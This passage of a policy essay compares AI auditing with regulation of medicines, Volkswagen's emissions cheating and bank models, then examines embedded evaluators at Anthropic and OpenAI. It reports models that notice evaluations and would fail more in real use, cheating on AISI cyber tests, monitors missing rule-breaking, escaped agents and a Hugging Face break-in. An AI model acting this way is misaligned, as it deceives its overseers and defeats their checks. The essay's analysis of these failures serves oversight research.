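The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said the agency's records had left out many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few misclassified warnings could change the result substantially.

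The 2012 study used more years of data and accounted for the disease each drug treats, how new the drug was and how experienced the company was. Compared with other drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new label warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers ran out of time for the last stage, when they settle the label's wording and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

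Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this too in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant with clean data and better controls. Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was in effect defending its own record, which is a reason to check the criticism but does not make it wrong.

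Later research offers some support for Carpenter's view of rushed decisions, but makes it harder to blame the fees, because regulators evidently rush to finish work by a convenient date whoever pays them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea and found that they surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even where no formal target applies. December had 18.6 percent of approvals, more than twice the 8.3 percent that an even spread over the year would give. Drugs approved during these surges were also linked to more hospitalisations and deaths.

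The evidence suggests, on balance, that deadline pressure does some harm, though how much is uncertain. None of these studies shows that reviewers favored the companies that paid the fees. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that drug safety might improve if the FDA had more flexible deadlines and steadily growing resources.

The FDA spent more than a year negotiating its next five-year fee agreement with drug companies, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), and Congress has to renew the program before it expires on September 30, 2027. Because the FDA needs a new agreement every five years, it has a reason to keep the industry reasonably satisfied.

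The fees have not protected the FDA from its own government either. Bilodeau (2026) reported that the agency lost many staff in 2025 and had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. The Democratic congressman Frank Pallone (2026) wrote to Congress's audit office that the agency's drug centers were still losing people in early 2026.

### Cars that recognised the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on carmakers to measure the exhaust of their own new models in a laboratory and send in the figures. It then repeated the test on a sample of the models. Both tests ran the cars on rollers through the same published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

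The EPA's tests could not reveal this, because the cars performed as well in government tests as in Volkswagen's. Outside researchers discovered it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show that diesel cars could run cleanly under strict American limits. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in the back of three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. Press reports put the cost at $50,000 to $70,000.

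In their 2014 report, the engineers found that on the road a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

The engineers had shown that something was wrong but not why, and the regulators took more than a year to find out. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. California's engineers kept testing and rejecting the explanations. The regulators then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests, which was in about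 11 million cars worldwide.

Regulators should have been looking for this. In 1998 the EPA had caught several truck-engine makers using a similar trick, and the settlement required them to test engines on the road. The West Virginia group had developed portable equipment for that work. But the EPA still did not routinely test cars on the road. AISI faces a related problem when a model detects that its surroundings are simulated, which it can do without anyone having programmed it to.

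### When borrowing did less harm

| Case | What the regulator borrowed | Separate information | Could it refuse approval? | Staff able to contest the firm's work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Engineers | Very little about MCAS before the first crash | Yes | Too few, and unaware of a key change | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| German banks | Risk estimates | A register of loans and defaults, filled in by the banks | Yes, model by model | Yes, but overstretched | Too little capital |
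| US medicines | Money | Detailed trial data, which its own staff analyse | Yes | Yes, in large numbers | Faster approvals; disputed safety cost |
| US diesel cars | Test results | Its own laboratory tests, then road tests by outsiders | Yes | Yes, once alerted | Years of illegal pollution, then exposure |

Dependence generally did less harm when the regulator had information the firm did not control, could refuse approval, and employed people who could challenge the firm's engineers. The FDA came closest to meeting all three conditions. Its information is not fully independent, because drug companies run the clinical trials, but its statisticians can redo a company's analysis and reach a different conclusion. Although the companies paid for most of the reviewers, the most serious problem critics have documented is rushed reviews.

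Every regulator had the power to refuse approval, so that power doesn't explain why some cases went well and others badly. It helped only when the regulator knew there was something to object to. The FAA could have stopped the MAX but didn't know what MCAS had become. In the Volkswagen case, officials used the same kind of power to force a confession after road tests gave them a reason to use it.

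The car tests also show that a second measurement is not necessarily independent. The EPA had its own laboratory, equipment and staff, but Volkswagen knew in advance exactly what the test would be. A cheap test that the company did not expect was more useful than the EPA's expensive one.

Four cases cannot prove a general rule. Three of them are well known because something went wrong, and people rarely write long reports about borrowed engineers who did the job properly. Other cases of harmful dependence may also have gone undiscovered.

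The German banks do not fit the pattern well. Supervisors could refuse a bank's risk model, and they delayed approving many models until they were satisfied. Banks had to show that they had used a model internally for at least three years and check it against actual defaults every year. The central bank held the loan register. Yet the banks' estimates of default risk were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012.

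Supervisors missed the error partly because it was almost impossible to see in any single loan. If a bank puts a company's risk of default at 1.8 percent and the company then defaults, the estimate may still have been right. A supervisor could see the bias only by comparing thousands of loans over several years. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors didn't have the staff to examine them all at once. They also approved the models based on past performance, before banks had much reason to make the estimates low. Supervisors had the information needed to find the bias, but academics with access to the same register were the ones who found it.

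European car regulators had even less excuse for missing the cheating, because scientists at the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre had tested diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and reported in 2011 that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and national governments had known about such excess emissions for more than a decade, and that none of them had searched for cheating software before the American case. National authorities approved the cars, and carmakers could choose which country to apply in, so a strict authority could lose work to a more lenient one. It might also upset a large employer at home. The Commission had the scientists but could not fine carmakers. Since September 2020, it has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000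 per car.

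## Where do comparisons with single-industry regulators fail?

Some lessons from the regulators of cars, aircraft, medicines and bank loans do not apply to AI, because those regulators knew what each product was for. A diesel car is for carrying people on roads, so the EPA could set an exhaust limit and determine whether the car met it. But one person may use the same AI model to draft a contract, interpret a blood test and look for security flaws in a company's network.

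### No closed list of uses

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and they treat medical devices in much the same way. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from Britain's medicines and devices regulator on a February 2026 meeting, explains how this works for devices. The maker of a device states its "intended purpose", which covers what the device does, who will use it and how its results should affect care. This statement determines whether device law applies and how strictly, and it gives the regulator a specific task to test the device on.

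A general-purpose model has no such statement. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency said that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual tests (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This weakens the lesson that a well-informed regulator can rely on its power to refuse approval, because officials need a standard for what passes and what fails, and nobody can set one for every question a user might ask.

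The FDA is considering a competence test for AI models based on the way doctors qualify. Examiners don't test medical students on every possible patient, as Digital Health Insights notes in its account of the paper. But they can assume that a student who manages a rare complication will also manage the common ones. Models have less predictable gaps, so an exam designed for people may leave out the questions a model would fail.

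A regulator can also list forbidden harms instead of permitted uses. For example, it can require that a model give an amateur no useful help with a nerve agent, and officials can test for that whatever else the model does. This approach works for a few catastrophic dangers, but it works badly for ordinary mistakes in medicine or law, because a list of those would be as long as the list of uses.

Even drug regulators' lists of approved uses do not cover every use in practice, since doctors commonly prescribe drugs for other conditions. But a doctor makes that decision and answers for it, while someone who asks a chatbot at home may have no one to check its advice.

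### Expertise in separate agencies

Although the FAA had too few engineers, aviation regulators know both how an aircraft's parts fail and how those failures affect a flight. With AI, different agencies hold these two kinds of knowledge. Doctors at the FDA know what a wrong dose does to a child, and bank supervisors know how a bad credit model leads to losses, but the government's specialists in drawing out a model's hidden abilities mostly work in one small body, such as AISI.

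It is therefore less clear how to apply the lesson that a regulator should employ people who can challenge the firm's engineers. If a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, AISI's staff could measure how often the model gives different answers to the same application, but they wouldn't know how much variation a bank can tolerate. The bank supervisor might know that but not think to run the test.

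Agencies can lend each other staff, as America's nuclear security agency did when it helped Anthropic build its filter. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* called in 2024 for coordination across all regulated industries. Joint teams suit work on nuclear weapons, where the questions are few and urgent, but a central body with about 100 technical staff could not work that closely with every agency whose industry adopts AI.

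### No agreed failure rate

Aircraft designers work to a limit of less than about one aircraft-destroying failure per billion flight hours, and bank supervisors can compare a forecast with the defaults that follow. AI has no comparable limit and no long accident record. On November 30, 2026, AISI published a letter to the prime minister about the risks of automating AI research. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, developers set their own limits on acceptable danger, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards.

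Without such a record, auditors can't show that risk estimates are too low, as researchers did with the German banks. A low failure rate can also be misleading, because so many people use the same model. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns* (Nguyen, 2026). If each asked one question and one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, 23,000 people would get dangerous advice every week.

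Engineers have estimated the risk of disasters that had never happened. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a nuclear meltdown by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Reviewers concluded three years later that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, but it gave regulators a calculation they could examine and correct.

An AI auditor could try to estimate how often all the safeguards around a model would fail together by multiplying their individual failure rates. Suppose a filter misses 1 attack in 100, and a second system that monitors the model's actions also misses 1 in 100. Together they would miss 1 in 10,000 only if their failures were independent. An attacker who finds wording that gets past both could succeed every time. The model itself is even harder to assess this way because it has no separate parts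 with known failure rates.

### Changes after the audit

The FDA's system for devices assumes that a product will stay largely the same after approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A product built on a language model can change when someone edits its instructions, its filters or the sources it searches, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* points out. The developer of the underlying model may also replace it. Officials can therefore learn less from a careful review before release, like the FDA's review of drugs, about how such a product will work a few months later.

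Regulators already have a partial remedy. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a device maker describes in advance what it will change and how it will check each change. If it keeps to the plan, it does not need a new review. The FDA began accepting these plans in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

The plans work best when the device maker controls the whole product. A small company that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model may not know an update is coming. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect such updates and respond to them. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for close monitoring afterwards. Much of the work would then take place after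 patients have started using the product.

### Models that notice the test

A road test caught Volkswagen, but it is harder to surprise an AI model, which reads everything the tester gives it.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real sessions analysed from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures count only suspicions the models wrote down.

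Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tasks it classifies as real and in 0.1 percent of tasks it classifies as possible tests. It classifies 80 percent of tests and 10 percent of real tasks as possible tests.

Failure rate in testing = 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

Failure rate in real use = 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%

The model would fail almost four times as often in real use as in testing. More test runs would make the measured failure rate more precise without correcting this error. An auditor can't correct it by adding a safety margin either, because tests can also overstate the failure rate. For example, a model may attack a hospital's network more readily if it believes the network is simulated.

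The score may also be wrong because the model cheated by taking a shortcut to the answer, and so got credit for a skill it does not have. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities.

Auditors have looked for signs of such behavior in the reasoning that models write out before acting. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

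The closest equivalent to a road test for an AI model is a record of its behavior in real use. An auditor could take a random sample of sessions, remove the users' names and look for the failures that the laboratory test was meant to find. In the OpenAI study, models suspected a test much less often in real sessions, so these records should be more informative than laboratory tests. But the developer holds the records, many contain private information, and none exist until people start using the model. Developers could share records of their own staff's use earlier, although staff and customers use models differently.

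### When the developer supplies the auditor's tools

AI developers often supply the model under test, the servers it runs on and some of the software that reads the results, whereas Volkswagen didn't make the EPA's measuring equipment. In November Exame reported that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

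A monitor from the same family as the model it checks may have similar blind spots. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19 percent of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. When it was also given GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51 percent. OpenAI did not explain the increase or give the number of records, so the results are a reason for caution about such monitors but don't reliably show how often they fail.

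Governments also use AI in their own work, which gives them another reason to avoid a dispute with a developer. AISI has used frontier models to look for security weaknesses in its research platform. The FDA's reviewers also have an AI tool, and Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said in Healthcare Brew's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the 'AI revolution' at the agency* (2026) that AI tools had saved its staff 17,000 hours. In Britain, the promised model credits for biosecurity give the government a similar reason to avoid a dispute.

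All this makes it harder to get a second source of information outside the firm's control, which was the most useful protection in the older cases. Using a rival's model or an open-weight one as the monitor would have solved most of AISI's problem in November, but OpenAI had set the conditions for AISI's access to the reasoning. Auditors therefore need the right to choose their tools as well as access to the model.

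### One company facing many agencies

The overlap between these roles is also a problem for policy-network theory, which usually takes a sector as its unit of analysis. Marin and Mayntz describe networks as "anchored in policy sectors" and limited in size, because members must be able to deal with one another. They doubted that a network could have several hundred participants, and the largest ones in their book had about 80 each.

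OpenAI belongs to no single network of that kind. It negotiates with AISI over tests, with the White House over releases and with the EU AI Office over the code of practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI sit on a working group of Britain's national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, alongside makers of heart implants and skin-cancer software (MHRA, 2026). None of these groups sets terms for the others, and a decision in one can disrupt an agreement in another. For example, American security officials reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

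A company with many regulators may be able to play them off against one another. For example, it could give a health regulator generous access to a medical product, then cite that cooperation when refusing a security agency's request to see the underlying model. But the agencies could also combine their bargaining power. A developer that ignores AISI might reconsider if hospitals would not buy its products without AISI's report.

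Defenders of the theory could treat frontier development as a sector of its own, with perhaps five to ten companies in the United States that deal repeatedly with the same officials. This explains reasonably well who gets to test an unreleased model. It does not explain what happens to a patient who is harmed, because the hospitals, doctors and health regulators who know about the harm are mostly outside that sector.

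### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Suppose someone with diabetes feels sick, starts breathing fast and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot recommends seeing a doctor within a day or two, but the person has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and needs to go to hospital immediately.

Researchers found this kind of mistake in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 medical cases, varied each in 16 ways and collected 960 answers. In 52 percent of emergencies, its advice was not urgent enough, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, so it would have passed an exam made up of textbook emergencies, but it missed some cases of ketoacidosis and approaching respiratory failure.

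Newer models did better on a different test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 4 of 50 high-risk breathing cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The two tests used different cases, so comparing them can't establish how much ChatGPT improved. Both show that outsiders can find serious faults cheaply, without access to the models' weights.

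| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the product a medical device? | The device regulator, mainly from the maker's stated purpose |
| Does a device sold for sorting urgent cases send emergencies to hospital? | The device regulator, by testing the finished product |
| Had the model seen the test questions in training, or did it recognise the test? | A model-level auditor with training records and access to the model's internals |
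| Does the same fault affect other products built on the model? | A model-level auditor, with help from the companies that use it |
| How often does an ordinary chatbot harm people who use it for diagnosis? | No regulator routinely measures this |

A medical device regulator such as the FDA can demand evidence from a product's maker once the product falls under its rules, and it has doctors who know which errors can kill patients. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, but apparently none that use generative AI.

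Only a model-level auditor could properly investigate why the chatbot failed. The FDA plans to evaluate the finished device, and a device maker may know little about how the model it rents was trained. The agency has suggested that developers voluntarily submit "master files" about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. This would save every device maker from asking the same questions, but the FDA would still be relying on the developer's own account.

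Neither kind of regulator currently covers the question about ordinary chatbots. Under OpenAI's terms, ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment (National Law Review, *Health Care Without the Hospital*). Because medical device law depends on the maker's stated purpose, such a disclaimer can help keep a product outside that law, even if millions of people use the product for diagnosis. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026) calls this the "intended use dilemma". It also found that several developers limit what they will pay for harm. OpenAI's limit was the greater of $100 and the customer's last 12 months of fees.

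Many people at the MHRA's workshop thought disclaimers were not enough, and that regulators should look at what a product does. They distinguished "you may have this disease" from "you have this disease", and thought the second probably made the software a medical device. They also recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, because patients frustrated by a cautious, regulated product could switch to a general chatbot.

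Such a ban would also remove advice that helps people who cannot see a doctor. Makary defended the opposite policy in March 2026, when he called ChatGPT's occasional wrong answer "a lion we can't outrun". The US government has its own chatbot that answers medical questions. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions and found some of the answers wrong.

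Model-level auditors have mostly not examined ordinary medical errors. AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and the EU AI Office lists similar priorities. The Office could argue that bad advice to millions of people is a systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Office, but they seldom learn what happens to a patient after the chat ends.

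Courts may settle some of these questions and can order compensation, but they do not test upcoming models. In July 2026, a Florida man sued OpenAI over medical advice that he said had nearly killed him and accused the company of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

Britain's national commission recommended introducing new AI tools in healthcare gradually, monitoring them continuously and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Those powers will not help a patient using a general chatbot unless the law also covers products that their makers say have no medical purpose.

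### Sector regulators or a central body?

Governments can regulate uses of AI through existing agencies, which know the harms in their sectors. Many of these agencies already have the power to stop a bad product. The British government has broadly taken this approach. But a dozen regulators may each ask a developer about the same fault, and none may have staff who can find it. Some dangers also fall outside every sector. For example, developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and no health or banking regulator would come across the dangers of that use.

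Another approach is to regulate models centrally, so that the developer fixes a fault once for everyone. But it is hard to decide which models to cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this example to argue for regulating the company instead, with rules that would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing.

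Ball and Ramakrishnan take their precedents from finance and insurance, where products also change quickly. A bank examiner checks how the bank decides whom to lend to, rather than approving every loan. This approach suits AI products that are constantly updated. But it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, and it wouldn't show whether a chatbot's advice about chest pain is sound. They do not propose it as the only form of regulation.

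A third option is a central technical unit that works for the sector regulators. In the diabetes case, the FDA's doctors would write the test cases and decide which errors were unacceptable. The unit would check whether the model had recognised the test and whether other products shared the fault, and the FDA would act on the result. CAISI's testers had little say over what happened to their findings. This arrangement could also help with that weakness, because the unit's findings would go to a sector regulator with legal powers.

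But the unit would soon have a queue, and somebody would have to decide whether a bank's request came before a hospital's. If it served only the sector regulators, it would also neglect the internal models that none of them see. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how governments have added rules for frontier models on top of sector rules, which lets each sector regulator concentrate on what it knows. The medical case supports that division, but the central body should have to help the sector regulators as well as look for catastrophic risks. Otherwise, cases like that of the patient with diabetes will still fall outside the oversight of both.

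### Other risks that cross industries

Cybersecurity affects every industry, so it crossed the boundaries between regulators before AI did. Britain has handled it with something close to a shared technical unit. Under rules from 2018, separate authorities supervise essential services such as energy, water and transport, while the National Cyber Security Centre gives technical advice but does not enforce the rules. In the United States, Congress wrote cybersecurity duties into medical device law in 2022, so the FDA now assesses a risk that its doctors did not traditionally study.

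Risks to financial stability cross the boundaries between banks, insurers and investment funds. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created a council of financial regulators that can put a firm under stricter supervision if its failure would endanger others. The council has had trouble using this power, and in 2016 a judge overturned its decision to apply it to the insurer MetLife. The EU already lets financial authorities oversee technology suppliers, including cloud companies, on which many banks depend.

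Chemicals regulation is a good precedent for products with open-ended uses, since a solvent may go into paint, medicines or electronics. Under the EU's REACH law, manufacturers register a substance with a central agency and assess the uses they know about. A business whose use the supplier has not covered can ask the supplier to add it. Otherwise, the business generally has to assess the risk itself and tell the agency. A hospital could do something similar before using a general-purpose model for diagnosis. Because a patient at home could not, the developer would have to assess the ways it knows consumers use its chatbot.

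Even changing behavior under observation has a precedent in banking. Some banks have reduced their borrowing just before reporting dates, and regulators responded by asking for quarterly averages.

Most of the differences also occur in other industries, but AI combines them, which makes remedies borrowed from those industries less reliable. The chemicals agency can share one set of test results among many users because the properties of a chemical such as benzene don't change, while a developer can update a model overnight. Bank regulators can use quarterly averages because they have agreed on what to count. Britain's cybersecurity advisers can inspect a power company's network without asking the company which software they may use.

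## Can private auditors fill the gap?

A government that cannot hire enough testers could leave most of the work to private auditors and check only that they do it properly. Governments already do this with company accounts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for an industry of private AI auditors, both businesses and nonprofits, under public supervision.

They argue that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists, and adapt too slowly when developers change how they build models. They also think it unwise to give any single institution control over AI oversight. Events later in 2026 supported this second argument, when the nonprofit evaluator METR kept publishing its own assessments of American developers after the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its model reports.

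The argument about expertise is weaker, because private auditors recruit from the same small pool of people, although they may be able to offer recruits more. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is around seven times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, though the commitments may cover several years. Some of the people who proposed the system work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get work and influence from it.

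Under the proposal, auditors conducting a serious audit would examine the finished model, the company's full internal argument that the system is safe, samples of its training logs, and records of past incidents and of how the company used its computing power. They would also interview staff. To protect secrets, they could work on the company's computers at its offices, or divide the audit so that no one person saw everything. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as a financial auditor can.

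The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose also set requirements for the auditor:

| Level | Who audits | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One organisation or a small team | Disclosed conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Accredited auditors, with specialists for subjects such as biology | Waiting periods between jobs; income from several sources; disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
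| 3, high | Several accredited auditors, over years | Someone other than the developer pays | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government help | No shared dependencies between teams | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend first-level audits for every frontier developer and, soon, second-level audits for the leading ones. At $1 million each, second-level audits of eight developers would cost at least $8 million, though the researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

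### Why some audits may need a public body

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and favored public auditors where risks are severe and uncertain, firms are few and information is sensitive. Each of these conditions causes a different problem for a private auditor.

The threat of a lawsuit deters careless auditing less than it should when risks are severe or uncertain. An accounting firm that misses a fraud may have to compensate investors. But if an AI auditor passed a model that then helped someone start an epidemic, the harm would be far larger than anything the auditor or its insurer could pay for. When a risk is uncertain, it is also hard to show that an auditor was careless, because experts disagree about which tests it should have run.

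Because there are few frontier AI developers, each client matters more to an auditor's income. An auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its income when one leaves, compared with a third of 1 percent for an auditor with 300.

Sensitive information is a problem for private auditing. An auditor may learn the secrets of several rival developers, and it usually cannot see classified intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks. Auditors are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Public bodies have security problems too, as AISI's escaped agents showed.

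Brundage and colleagues accept part of this case. They think the highest level of assurance would probably need a government to provide legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. They disagree with Stein and colleagues mostly about who should do the deep testing below that level.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised "employee-like access".

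Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

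The accord is one page long and does not say how the reviews should work, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Each company has therefore been able to choose its own auditors and negotiate who pays them and what they may publish. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that ended an audit early would embarrass itself, but a court could not enforce the accord against it.

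### Auditors inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and much the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague. The team does not see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the design of the models. It works apart from the rest of METR, so METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

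METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

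Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a group with Anthropic to sell them services built on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales as well as auditing fees.

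### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. The assessors look at different things:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months. They are investigating whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** is looking for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
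- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role resembles contract work more than an audit. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

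Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The team can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to learn about these models.

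The programme also limits what assessors can do with information from employees. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions. OpenAI approves a list of employees for Apollo to talk to, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

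| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Narrow categories agreed beforehand; no veto |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms still unsettled in October; Anthropic reserves approval of reports by new evaluators |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
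| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce, except for computing and equipment | Non-public information and all results on internal models |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for "responsible disclosure periods". These can give a company time to fix a fault before criminals read about it, but they could also keep a finding from the public until after a release.

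No law requires either company to continue. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the two sides have not settled the details. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which any of several developers could withdraw partway through for any reason. An auditor can also leave, but that hurts the company much less than losing access hurts the auditor.

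### Do these auditors criticise their hosts?

METR has published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less definite and called it plausible that the overall gain exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Someone with only the public report could not have made this criticism.

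METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and the company had answered more than two dozen of their questions.

But METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how dependence on access can affect even an auditor that takes no money from the company. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI expecting to stay two days. They found gaps in the data, stayed six days over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they relied heavily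 on AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or incomplete.

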